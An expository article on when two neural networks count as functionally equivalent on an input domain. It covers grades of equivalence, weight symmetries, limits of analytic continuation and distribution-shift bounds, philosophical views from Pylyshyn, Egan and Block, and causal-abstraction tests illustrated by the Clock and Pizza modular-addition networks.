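# Functional Equivalence of Neural Networks Relative to an Input Domain

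## What it means for two networks to agree on a set of inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input such as an image or a passage of text, written as a list of numbers, and returns an output, such as a score for each possible label. Two networks are functionally equivalent on a stated set of inputs, called an input domain, if they return the same output for every input in it. The domain matters because two networks can match on every input anyone has tried and still differ on others. Engineers rely on some claim of equivalence when they replace a large network with a smaller one or retrain a model on newer data, as do researchers when they study one network to learn about another. Such a claim is more useful when it covers the inputs that matter for the task and the outputs match closely.

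### Networks, training and distributions

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant (its bias, counted here among the weights), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once the weights are fixed, the network is a single function. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) defines a network this way, as a map from an input domain to an output domain with the weights frozen after training.

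Training sets a network's weights. It usually starts from random values and changes them in many small steps, each of which reduces the network's error on a batch of examples. The random seed is a number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed normally end with different weights.

The examples come from a training distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible input. Inputs drawn from that distribution are in-distribution, and inputs drawn from a different one are out-of-distribution. Test inputs are normally assumed to come from the training distribution too. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) note in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* that this assumption often fails in practice, for instance because hospitals differ in their scanners,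 protocols and patients.

A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a network's internal layers. Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, often because the teacher is too large to run on a phone.

### Grades of equivalence

"The same output" can be a strict demand or a loose one. For two networks f and g and a domain X, the literature uses four main grades:

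- Exact equivalence: f(x) = g(x) for every x in X.
- Equivalence within a tolerance ε: the distance between f(x) and g(x) is less than ε for every x in X. The distance might be the largest gap between any two matching scores, or the sum of all the gaps.
- Top-1 equivalence, for classifiers: f and g rank the same class first for every x in X, though their scores may differ.
- Agreement rate: the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which f and g give the same answer, right or wrong.

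*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends equivalence within a tolerance ε for regression, where the output is a quantity, and top-1 equivalence for classification. Exact equivalence implies every weaker grade, but these two do not imply each other. Scores of (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) are within any reasonable tolerance of each other but pick different classes, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) pick the same class but are far apart. If f's top score leads the runner-up by at least 2ε and every score differs by less than ε between the networks, then g must choose the same class, because the lead shrinks by less than 2ε.

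Agreement rate is the weakest of the four grades. Top-1 equivalence on X implies 100% agreement under any distribution over X, but a rate of 99% does not show which inputs make up the other 1%, and they may all be of one kind. Agreement rate is also the only grade that one can estimate from a sample. The other three must hold for every input, so establishing them requires a proof, which software can sometimes produce for small networks.

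Eleftheriadis and colleagues also point out that exact and top-1 equivalence are transitive (if f matches g and g matches h, then f matches h), but equivalence within a tolerance is not, because the differences can add up. If a company updates a model ten times, keeping each version within ε of the one before, the final version can differ from the original by almost 10ε. Agreement rates drift in the same way, since ten updates that each change 1% of answers can change up to 10% in total.

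### Why equal accuracy is weaker than agreement

The most common informal test of equivalence, which treats two networks as interchangeable if their benchmark scores match, is weaker than any of these grades. Two classifiers that are each 84% accurate agree wherever both are right, so they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. They disagree on 16% + 16% = 32% of inputs if their errors never overlap, and on 0% if they make the same mistakes on the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the general bounds. For error rates e and e′, disagreement lies between |e − e′| and e + e′ (or 100%, if that is smaller).

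Real pairs tend to fall somewhere in between. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites the generalization disagreement equality, which states that the expected disagreement between independently trained networks is roughly their error rate. Here that would be 16%. If the networks' errors were independent, they would disagree on 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27%, of inputs in a two-class problem. The lower figure means that networks tend to make errors on the same hard inputs.

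The regularity is loose, though. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the language model RoBERTa-large further on a range of standard tasks, using five seeds and changing nothing else, and compared all ten pairs of resulting networks on each task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85% and the pairs disagreed on only 5% of questions, a third of the error rate. On COPA, where the model chooses between two options, accuracy was 73.2% and the pairs disagreed on 32.4% of questions, more than the error rate of 26.8%. Both networks in a COPA pair were right on 57% of questions and both were wrong on about 11%.

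*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains that raw agreement is a flawed measure because two accurate models often agree by chance, simply because both are usually right. One remedy is to rescale agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance at the models' accuracies and 1 is perfect agreement. Rescaling the averages above gives about 0.8 for BoolQ and less than 0.2 for COPA, so the COPA networks had similar scores but agreed only a little more than chance would predict.

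*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) lists predictive multiplicity, the Rashomon effect and, in industry, churn as names for this kind of disagreement. The Rashomon effect gives its name to the "Rashomon set", which contains all the models whose error is close to the best.

### An example by hand

A few very small networks show that different weights can give the same function, and that two networks can agree on every input in a domain but differ outside it.

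The single neuron f(x) = relu(x) computes the same function as 2·relu(x/2), although their weights differ. The second network halves the input before applying relu and doubles the result afterward. Both give 3 at x = 3 and 0 at x = −4, and they match at every other number, so they agree on every input domain.

Now compare f with g(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 1), which has a second neuron. When x ≤ 1, x − 1 is zero or negative, so the second neuron outputs zero. Then g(x) = relu(x), and the two networks are exactly equivalent on that domain. When x > 1, the second neuron is active and g(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. At x = 3, f outputs 3 and g outputs −1.

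Suppose every training and test input lies at or below 1. Then f and g give the same outputs on all of them, so neither testing nor training can distinguish the two. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every example has no effect on the error, so gradient descent leaves its weights at their random initial values (unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights toward zero, as many do). The network's output at x = 3 then depends on the random seed used to set those values.

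### Weight changes that leave the function alone

The pair relu(x) and 2·relu(x/2) illustrates a general symmetry. For any positive constant c, relu(cz) = c·relu(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also preserves the output for every activation function, because the next layer only adds up their contributions. Rescaling fails for the S-shaped activations tanh and sigmoid, but flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights preserves the output, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

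These symmetries make an enormous number of weight settings equivalent. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a single layer of 128 neurons, which has 128! orderings, or about 3.9 × 10²¹⁵, before any rescaling. The paper also proves that reordering and positive rescaling, alone or combined, are the only sufficiently smooth transformations that preserve a ReLU network's function at every setting of its weights. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger result for tanh networks, a 1993 theorem by Fefferman and Markel that the function determines the architecture and the weights, up to reordering and sign flips.

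Some ReLU networks' weights can be changed in ways beyond the general symmetries without changing the function the network computes. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that networks with some kind of extra freedom take up a positive share of the space of possible weights.

Other changes preserve the function only on a particular domain. The silent neuron in g is one case. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes another, in which the inputs never vary in some direction. If a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the weights attached to that pixel are always multiplied by zero, so changing them doesn't alter the network's output on the training data. It can affect the output on an image where that pixel is bright.

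A difference in weights is therefore poor evidence that two networks compute different functions, and so is a difference found by naively comparing their representations. For example, relu(x) and 2·relu(x/2) give the same output for every x, but at x = 3 the neuron in the first has activity 3 and the neuron in the second has activity 1.5.

### From part of the input space to the rest

Agreement on an open region guarantees agreement across a connected open domain if both networks are analytic there, meaning that around every point each network's function equals a convergent power series. *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (2023) states this result, the identity theorem, for functions of several variables. The region can be any nonempty open subset of the domain, however small. The power series around one point determines the function nearby, which determines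 it a little further out, and so on across the domain.

Many networks meet the condition. *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More* (2025) proves that tanh, sigmoid, softmax, GELU and SiLU are analytic, and that sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extends this to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. If the activation is analytic, a transformer's final representation is an analytic function of its weights and of the lists of numbers that encode its input words.

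ReLU has a corner at zero, where no power series fits, so the theorem fails for ReLU networks, as f and g showed. A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that the outermost piece continues in a straight line forever, whatever the true relation does there. Two ReLU networks can match on a whole region and start to differ at the first crease beyond it.

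However, according to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), two ReLU networks of the same shape that agree on a suitable set of inputs must, under certain conditions, have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling, and so must agree everywhere. The conditions have to exclude pairs like f and g, because giving f a second neuron with an outgoing weight of zero makes the shapes match without changing either function.

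The identity theorem has limited practical use because it requires exact agreement on an open region, while testing covers only finitely many points. Given any analytic function and test points x₁ to xₙ, adding a multiple of (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) gives another analytic function that agrees with the original at every test point but can differ from it by any amount elsewhere. The problem is worse for language models, because the possible prompts up to a given length form a finite set of separate points. Even if two transformers matched on every one of these prompts, the theorem would not apply, because the set contains no open region.

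Approximate agreement on a region gives no better guarantee about inputs outside it. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that knowing an analytic function to within ε on a region, for any ε above zero, implies "no bounds whatsoever" on its value at any point outside. A bound exists if the function is also known to stay within fixed limits on a larger region of the complex plane, but it can be very weak. In a strip of half-width 1, data accurate to 16 digits at one end (about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic) guarantee roughly four digits at distance 1 and less than one at distance 2. Trefethen reports that three digits at distance 2π would require starting with 45,000 digits.

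The theorem's contrapositive, which is more useful in practice, is that two analytic networks that differ on any input can agree only on a set of measure zero. Networks trained from different seeds almost never compute exactly the same function, so their scores will differ slightly almost everywhere. Since exact equivalence holds either everywhere or almost nowhere, empirical work has to rely on the weaker grades of equivalence.

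### From one distribution to another

Agreement rates do carry over to new inputs in one case, and the argument needs no facts about the networks at all. Let A be the set of inputs on which two networks disagree, and suppose A has probability 1% under the old distribution. Suppose also that no input is more than 10 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old. Adding up the new probabilities over A then gives at most 10 times the old total, so the networks disagree on at most 10% of new inputs. In symbols, with densities p (old) and q (new) and a ceiling B on the ratio q/p,

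Q(A) = ∫_A (q/p)·p dx ≤ B·P(A).

Ma and colleagues use the ceiling B to measure how far two distributions have moved apart, with B = 1 meaning no shift. The bound on disagreement cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the new distribution may put its extra weight on exactly the inputs in A. Once B reaches 100, a 1% disagreement rate gives a bound of 100%, which is uninformative.

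They also study a milder condition that limits only the average of the squared ratio under the old distribution, so the ratio can be very large on rare inputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives Q(A) ≤ √(V²·P(A)), where V² is the limit on that average. If V² = 10 and the networks disagree on 1% of inputs under the old distribution, they disagree on at most about 32% under the new one.

Testing can bound how often two networks disagree. If they agree on all of 10,000 inputs drawn independently from a distribution, then with 95% confidence their disagreement rate under that distribution is below about 0.03%. If no input is more than B = 10 times as likely under a new distribution, the rate there is below about 0.3%. B is hard to determine, and it can be large even when each feature shifts only slightly. If each of 100 independent features has a value that becomes 1.1 times as likely,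 an input with all of those values becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times as likely.

If the new distribution includes inputs that the old one never produces, the ratio is infinite there and the bound gives no limit. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the old data do not constrain the labels a network is supposed to learn outside the range of the old distribution, and no amount of that data can be used to estimate how those labels change. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise finds that error on such inputs cannot in general be estimated consistently "without further assumptions". Similarly, if 30% of new inputs are of a kind never seen before, two networks' agreement on the old inputs does not limit how often they disagree on that 30%. For f and g, the old distribution covered numbers up to 1, so x =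 3 was outside it.

### Four views of what the further assumptions should be

One view identifies a network with its input-output function. Two networks are then the same exactly when they have the same extension (the full set of input-output pairs), and a claim about untested inputs needs either a test or a proof. A second view identifies a network with the algorithm it runs. Two networks are then equivalent when they share a mechanism, the internal steps that turn input into output, and knowing the mechanism justifies predictions about new inputs. A third view holds that the learner's inductive bias, whatever leads it to prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well, determines how a network behaves on inputs the data don't cover. A fourth view holds that performance in training predicts performance elsewhere well enough that one seldom needs to look inside the network.

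## The view that a network is its input-output function

The extensional view identifies a network with its set of input-output pairs, as mathematicians do with functions, so how the network computes its outputs is irrelevant. On this view, "same function, different mechanism" is shorthand for "same outputs on this domain, different mechanism". For example, the one-neuron and two-neuron networks f and g match only for x ≤ 1, so they count as two functions that agree there, not one function with two mechanisms.

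### The case for the view

Two networks that work differently inside can still compute the same function, as relu(x) and 2·relu(x/2) do. Anyone who only wants to predict outputs can ignore such a difference. If an internal difference does change the output for some input, the networks compute different functions, and running both on that input would show it. A complete list of inputs and outputs would therefore be enough to predict the output for any input.

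Networks trained from different random seeds almost never compute exactly the same function. Researchers who report that two networks solved a task by different mechanisms have usually compared their outputs only on a test set. On the extensional view, they have found two different functions that agree on that set. To show convincingly that different mechanisms can compute the same function, researchers need a domain small enough to check in full, such as the number pairs given to networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

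Cognitive scientists faced a similar question when they compared computer programs with people. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak equivalence from strong equivalence. According to *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a reply in an archived course discussion, weak equivalence requires only that two systems match in input and output, while strong equivalence also requires the same program.

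Pylyshyn thought weak equivalence was not enough to explain the mind. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), he pointed out that computers do arithmetic with binary operations that people don't use, so a program can match a person's answers without showing how the person reached them.

However, one of his examples supports the extensional view. A sealed box emits electrical spikes, and a double spike usually comes before a single one. The order reverses after two long-short pairs. A simple program could reproduce this pattern, but it would reveal nothing about the box, which is transmitting English in Morse code. The double spike is *i*, the single spike is *e*, and the two long-short pairs together are *c*, so the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted French or German, the pattern would disappear.

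Pylyshyn uses the example to separate what a system represents from how it works. But an observer can tell the program and the box apart without opening the box, by watching it in more situations. The two computed different functions and seemed equivalent because the observer had seen only English.

### One function, many machines

In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), the philosopher Frances Egan argues that knowing which function a system computes can be explanatory even if nobody knows how its parts compute it. On her definition, a physical system adds if we can match its states with numbers so that the states for n and m together cause the state for n + m. A pocket calculator and a human brain both meet this definition, though they very likely use different algorithms.

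Egan's opponents, the "new mechanists", hold that a model explains an ability only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts of the underlying mechanism. Her counterexample is a model of how the brain holds the eyes still. A network in the brainstem adds up signals about the eyes' velocity to keep track of their position. Only the state of the whole network encodes this position, not any neuron or group of neurons within it. The model therefore explains the ability even though its variable for eye position corresponds to no part of the mechanism.

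Egan's functions are more than lists of inputs and outputs, though. She holds that a calculator literally computes addition, which has infinitely many inputs, even though its display limits the numbers it can handle. A strict extensionalist would have to say the calculator computes a different function, which matches addition only up to perhaps eight digits.

Her account also allows for mistakes. If a wet calculator returns 13 for 7 + 5, it has added wrongly. On the strict view, 13 is the value of the function the calculator computes, so it has made no mistake. The extensionalist can reply that a mistake is a departure from the function the user wanted. Engineers measure a network's error this way, by comparing its outputs with the correct labels.

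In philosophy, multiple realizability is the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental states. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, trace the thesis to Hilary Putnam's work in 1967 and cite Jerry Fodor (1974) for the argument that it makes psychology independent of neuroscience. They consider deep networks the most plausible artificial examples so far, and cite work on language processing and on speech, music and object recognition.

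The extensional view is more cautious about such examples, because naming the same objects in a set of photographs shows only that a network and a person agree on those photographs. McGrath and Russin accept that demonstrating a specific case will take more work. They also distinguish a strict sense of "implementation", which the extensional view applies to every comparison, from a loose one. The rules of chess specify every legal move, so a game with any other moves is not chess, whatever the players use as pieces. Psychologists' constructs, such as "executive function", are much vaguer, so systems that behave differently can all count as implementing them.

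Multiple realizability gives the view only partial support. Putnam's theory, functionalism, defines a mental state by its causal role, which includes its effects on other internal states. Two systems could give the same outputs without sharing any of these states. Multiple realizability is therefore a reason to ignore a system's material, but not its internal organization.

### Block's lookup table

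In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that two systems can behave identically even if only one is intelligent. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so in principle a huge team could list all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps using the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Block's example of the unintelligent system is a machine that stores this list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

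This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed. Block says it still has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He estimates that the list might need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he argues that this doesn't matter, because one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

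Some philosophers reject Block's diagnosis. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior rather than its internal processes.

The extensionalist can answer more simply that whether two systems are equivalent is a separate question from whether either is intelligent. Block's argument depends on the equivalence, since the machine is a counterexample only if it replies as an intelligent speaker would. If every stored reply is exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, anyone can predict her next reply by looking it up in the table.

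The example is a bigger problem for the extensional view when inputs fall outside the domain. Block also imagines a computer that simulates every particle in a person's body and types what the person would type. For an hour, this computer and the table could give the same replies. Then the table runs out of entries, while the simulator can keep solving the same equations for a year. Someone who knows how the two machines work can predict this difference without a test. The extensionalist can say that a 61-minute conversation would also reveal it, but a tester who knew only the first hour's replies would have no particular reason to try one.

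### Choosing the domain

A list of inputs and outputs does not determine which inputs matter, and that choice can change whether two networks count as equivalent. Suppose network A classifies handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images with 256 shades of gray. Network B is a copy of A with one extra connection, which makes "8" the top answer whenever the top-left pixel is not completely black.

If that corner pixel is black in every training image, A and B are exactly equivalent on those images. If a new scanner leaves a pale edge on 2% of its images, A and B agree on at least 98% of them. But on all possible pixel arrays, weighted equally, the corner pixel is black in only one array out of 256, so B almost always answers "8". If A answers "8" for a tenth of the arrays, the two networks agree on only about 10% of them.

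There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ such arrays, and nearly all of them look like static, so few users would care about the last figure. The domain of "all natural images" seems better, but it has no exact boundary. For instance, it is unclear whether it includes a badly scanned page.

With language models, one can also choose between requiring agreement on every input and measuring how often the models agree. Suppose two models differ only when the prompt contains a secret phrase of ten tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random string of 1,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10⁴⁴ chance of containing the phrase. The models therefore agree on practically 100% of random strings, and also of ordinary prompts if nobody uses the phrase by accident. Yet they are not equivalent on the set of all token strings, and an attacker who knows the phrase can make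 them disagree at will.

The natural reply is that the purpose of the comparison determines the domain. A post office needs two networks to agree on the handwritten digits found on envelopes, while a security team needs them to agree on anything an attacker might type. Egan likewise adds facts about the normal environment to her account. She cites a theory that the visual system works out a moving object's shape by finding the one rigid shape that fits several views of it. This method gives the right answer only because most objects in our world are rigid.

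This reply is reasonable, but it requires information that the input-output function doesn't contain. It also requires a forecast of the inputs the network will receive, and the post office may not know that its next scanner will leave pale edges.

### Choosing the output

A language model's output could mean its top-ranked answer, its probabilities or the text it produces by random sampling. Suppose model A gives "yes" a 60% probability and "no" 40% on some question, while model B gives them 90% and 10%. The models have the same top answer, but their probabilities differ by 30 percentage points. If each model samples one answer independently, they agree 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Two independent samples from A agree 52% of the time, so by this measure A is more similar to B than to itself.

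The odd result arises because sampled text depends on a random number as well as the prompt. The extensionalist can fix this by treating the probabilities as the output, or by counting the random number as part of the input. If both runs use the same random number, A always agrees with itself and agrees with B 70% of the time.

A deeper problem is that the function a device computes can depend on what its inputs and outputs mean. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Oron Shagrir describes an electronic gate that connects pressure sensors to a robotic arm. Its output voltage is high if at least one of its two input voltages is high. If high voltage means "pressure", the gate computes OR, because its output signals pressure when there is pressure on the left or the right. If low voltage means "pressure", the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low.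 The gate's physical behavior is the same in both cases, but a different logical function explains the arm's movement in each.

Shagrir proposes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. He notes that other philosophers appeal instead to the gate's causal connections, its environment or the purposes of the person explaining it. Some leave the logical interpretation out of the theory of computation.

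Engineers specify the code for an artificial network's inputs and outputs, so the problem has a practical answer there. If one classifier lists its cat score first and another lists its dog score first, their outputs for the same cat might be (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). These differ as lists of numbers but agree once they are labeled. Equivalence is therefore relative to a code as well as to a domain. Nobody has specified a code for the neurons inside a network, so a claim that one of them computes OR is open to Shagrir's objection.

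Shagrir also points out that people can group a system's physical states in more than one way. Similarly, a bank can use different cutoffs to turn a network's scores into decisions. If two networks give an applicant scores of 0.85 and 0.95, they lead to the same decision with a cutoff of 0.5 but different decisions with a cutoff of 0.9.

### What the view predicts about new inputs

The extensional view's definition of sameness only follows mathematical usage, so evidence cannot refute it. But the view also suggests a claim that could be false, namely that people learn how a network behaves on new inputs by testing it on them, and that studying its mechanism is at most a means to that end.

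Internal details can still be useful clues on this view. McGrath and Russin imagine someone trying to work out the rules of chess by watching people play. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which suggests they move in the same way. An extensionalist can accept this clue and add that only the moves themselves can confirm it. The view would be hard to defend if people who studied a network's mechanism predicted its outputs on untested inputs better than people who spent the same effort on testing.

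The main weakness of the claim is that a list of tested inputs and outputs implies nothing about the output for an untested input. Egan says that her descriptions support predictions far beyond the observed data because they specify a function intensionally, typically by an algorithm for computing it. For example, the description "it adds" lets us predict the answers to sums that nobody has tried. However, many rules fit any finite list, a problem that the philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke made famous.

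If new inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, the extensionalist can rely on the statistical limits on disagreement instead of a rule. Those limits do not cover new kinds of input. For these, the extensionalist has to run new tests or assume something about the network that its past outputs do not establish.

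## The view that a network is the algorithm it runs

A network's algorithm determines its outputs on new inputs, which a list of tested inputs and outputs does not. The algorithmic view therefore counts two networks as equivalent when they run the same steps. Their shared algorithm is the reason to expect them to behave the same on new inputs, and past agreement is only indirect evidence that they share one.

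### Strong equivalence and Marr's levels

Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, which requires two systems to run the same program, is a classic statement of this idea. Bubble sort and merge sort are weakly equivalent, since both turn any list into a sorted one. They are not strongly equivalent, because bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and combines them.

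Whether two machines run the same program depends on which operations count as basic, because one machine may multiply in a single operation and another by repeated addition. Pylyshyn therefore compared systems relative to their functional architecture, the basic operations from which a system builds its programs. He also wanted evidence beyond the answers themselves, such as how long people take to produce them. For example, doubling the length of a long list roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in bubble sort but only slightly more than doubles it in merge sort, so an observer could tell the two apart by timing them.

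Measuring how long a neural network takes to run usually gives little evidence about which algorithm it uses, because most networks do the same arithmetic for every input of a given size. But researchers can read and change any number inside a network, which psychologists cannot do with a brain.

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system. The computational level covers what function the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and steps, and the implementational level covers its physical parts. A mechanical and an electronic cash register differ at the implementational level, but both may use the same algorithm, adding digits from right to left and carrying. Under the algorithmic view, two networks are equivalent if they match at Marr's algorithmic level.

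Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in one sense we already know everything about how a network works, because we know its weights and activation functions. But people can't follow a description in those terms. So the view needs a test of whether a simple algorithm describes the network accurately or is only plausible.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping internal values

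Causal abstraction provides such a test. A high-level algorithm describes a network if changing an internal variable of the network has the effect that the algorithm predicts. The researcher proposes an alignment, which matches each variable in the algorithm with a group of neurons, and then tests the alignment with causal interventions.

The usual intervention is an interchange. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), the source input, and records the activity at that location. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), the base input, with the recorded activity pasted in. If the location holds x + y, its value is now 9 instead of 3, and the network should output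 9 + 3 = 12. Any other output counts against the hypothesis.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a finite set of inputs X, with A(b, s) and N(b, s) as the outputs of the algorithm and the network on base b after a swap from source s,

accuracy = (number of pairs (b, s) with A(b, s) = N(b, s)) / |X|².

If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the test just compares outputs. Testing for weak equivalence is therefore a special case, and swaps between different inputs provide evidence beyond it.

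A tiny network in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, shows how much the extra evidence can matter. It computes logical AND on inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, using two internal neurons:

h₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y, h₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y, answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.

The sum is 1.05 for (1, 1) and at most 0.55 for the other three inputs, so every answer is right. Suppose h₁ stands for x and h₂ for y. If we take (0, 1) as the base and paste in h₁ from (1, 0), the algorithm has x = 1 and y = 1 and gives "true", but the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and it gives "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the accuracy is 81.25%. A single training step on one failed swap raised the accuracy to 100% and left the answers to all four ordinary inputs unchanged.

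The two versions of the network are top-1 equivalent on the four inputs, but they differ elsewhere. The input (0.90, 0.91), which might be a noisy reading of (1, 1), puts the original network in almost exactly the state that the failed swap created. The original network then outputs "false", while the retrained network outputs "true". The internal test on the four inputs therefore revealed a difference on a new input. In a larger network, a swap may create a state that no input can produce, and its failure then need not affect any user.

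### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is the standard example of a task that two networks can solve by apparently different algorithms. The task is to add a and b and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59.

Many of the networks place each number n on a circle at angle wn, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, neighboring numbers are 30° apart, like the hours on a clock face.

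The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, then works as follows:

1. Turn a and b into the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply their coordinates to add the angles, using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same points but never multiplies them:

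1. Turn a and b into points on the circle, as above.
2. Take the point halfway between them. It lies on the line through the center at angle w(a + b)/2, at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the center.
3. Double the angle to w(a + b), using absolute values. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t makes this possible, and it also removes the ambiguity about which side of the center the midpoint is on.
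4. Give each candidate c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The formulas differ only in the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart a and b are. For 8 + 2 with p = 12 and k = 1, the Clock adds 240° and 60° to get 300°. Its score is 1 for c = 10, about 0.87 for 9 and 11, and −1 for 4. For the Pizza, 8 and 2 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the center, the factor is cos 90° = 0, and every candidate scores 0. The midpoint of 7 and 1 is also the center, although 7 + 1 = 8, so the sum can't be determined from the midpoint.

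With one frequency, the Pizza therefore fails on the 12 pairs that are exactly opposite and gives the right top answer on the other 132. It agrees with the Clock on about 92% of the 144 pairs.

### How extra frequencies repair the Pizza

A second frequency arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order, so a pair that is opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The network adds up the scores from all its circles. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the factors are about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.13, so the answer depends almost entirely on the circle with frequency 17. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on any circle, so each circle contributes at least a little to the score for the correct sum.

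This repair fails for 8 + 2 when p = 12. Every odd frequency puts 8 and 2 opposite each other, so it contributes nothing. The even frequencies put 8 and 2 at the same point, which makes the factor 1, but they also put 4 and 10 at the same point and give them equal scores. So no combination of ordinary Pizza frequencies can distinguish the correct answer, 10, from 4.

Zhong and colleagues also found a second kind of circle, the "accompanying pizza", which does break it. It doubles the angles of the original numbers before averaging and subtracts the result, which gives the score −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)). For 8 + 2, the first factor is −cos 180° = 1, so the score peaks at 10. For 5 + 5, the first factor is −1, so the correct answer gets the lowest score, and at equal strength the accompanying pizza would cancel the ordinary Pizza. If it is added at half strength, the correct answer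 scores highest for every pair. The table gives the score of the correct answer for three sums that equal 10, with p = 12 and k = 1.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza | Pizza with half-strength companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 + 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the companion, the score of the correct answer stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for all 144 pairs and is always the highest, so the repaired Pizza is top-1 equivalent to the Clock on the entire domain. The two networks' scores still differ.

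With p = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs, few enough to check them all, and the trained Clock and Pizza networks both answer every one correctly. However, the scores they give differ. Zhong and colleagues hold a − b fixed and measure how much the correct answer's score still varies, relative to its overall variation. This measure, called distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the score depends only on a − b. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

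They also removed circles from the networks. With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. Three circles gave 91.4%, and adding their three companions gave 100%. The Clock network reached 100% with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy didn't depend on a − b. So the difference in mechanism predicts how each network fails when damaged, even though both give the same answers when intact.

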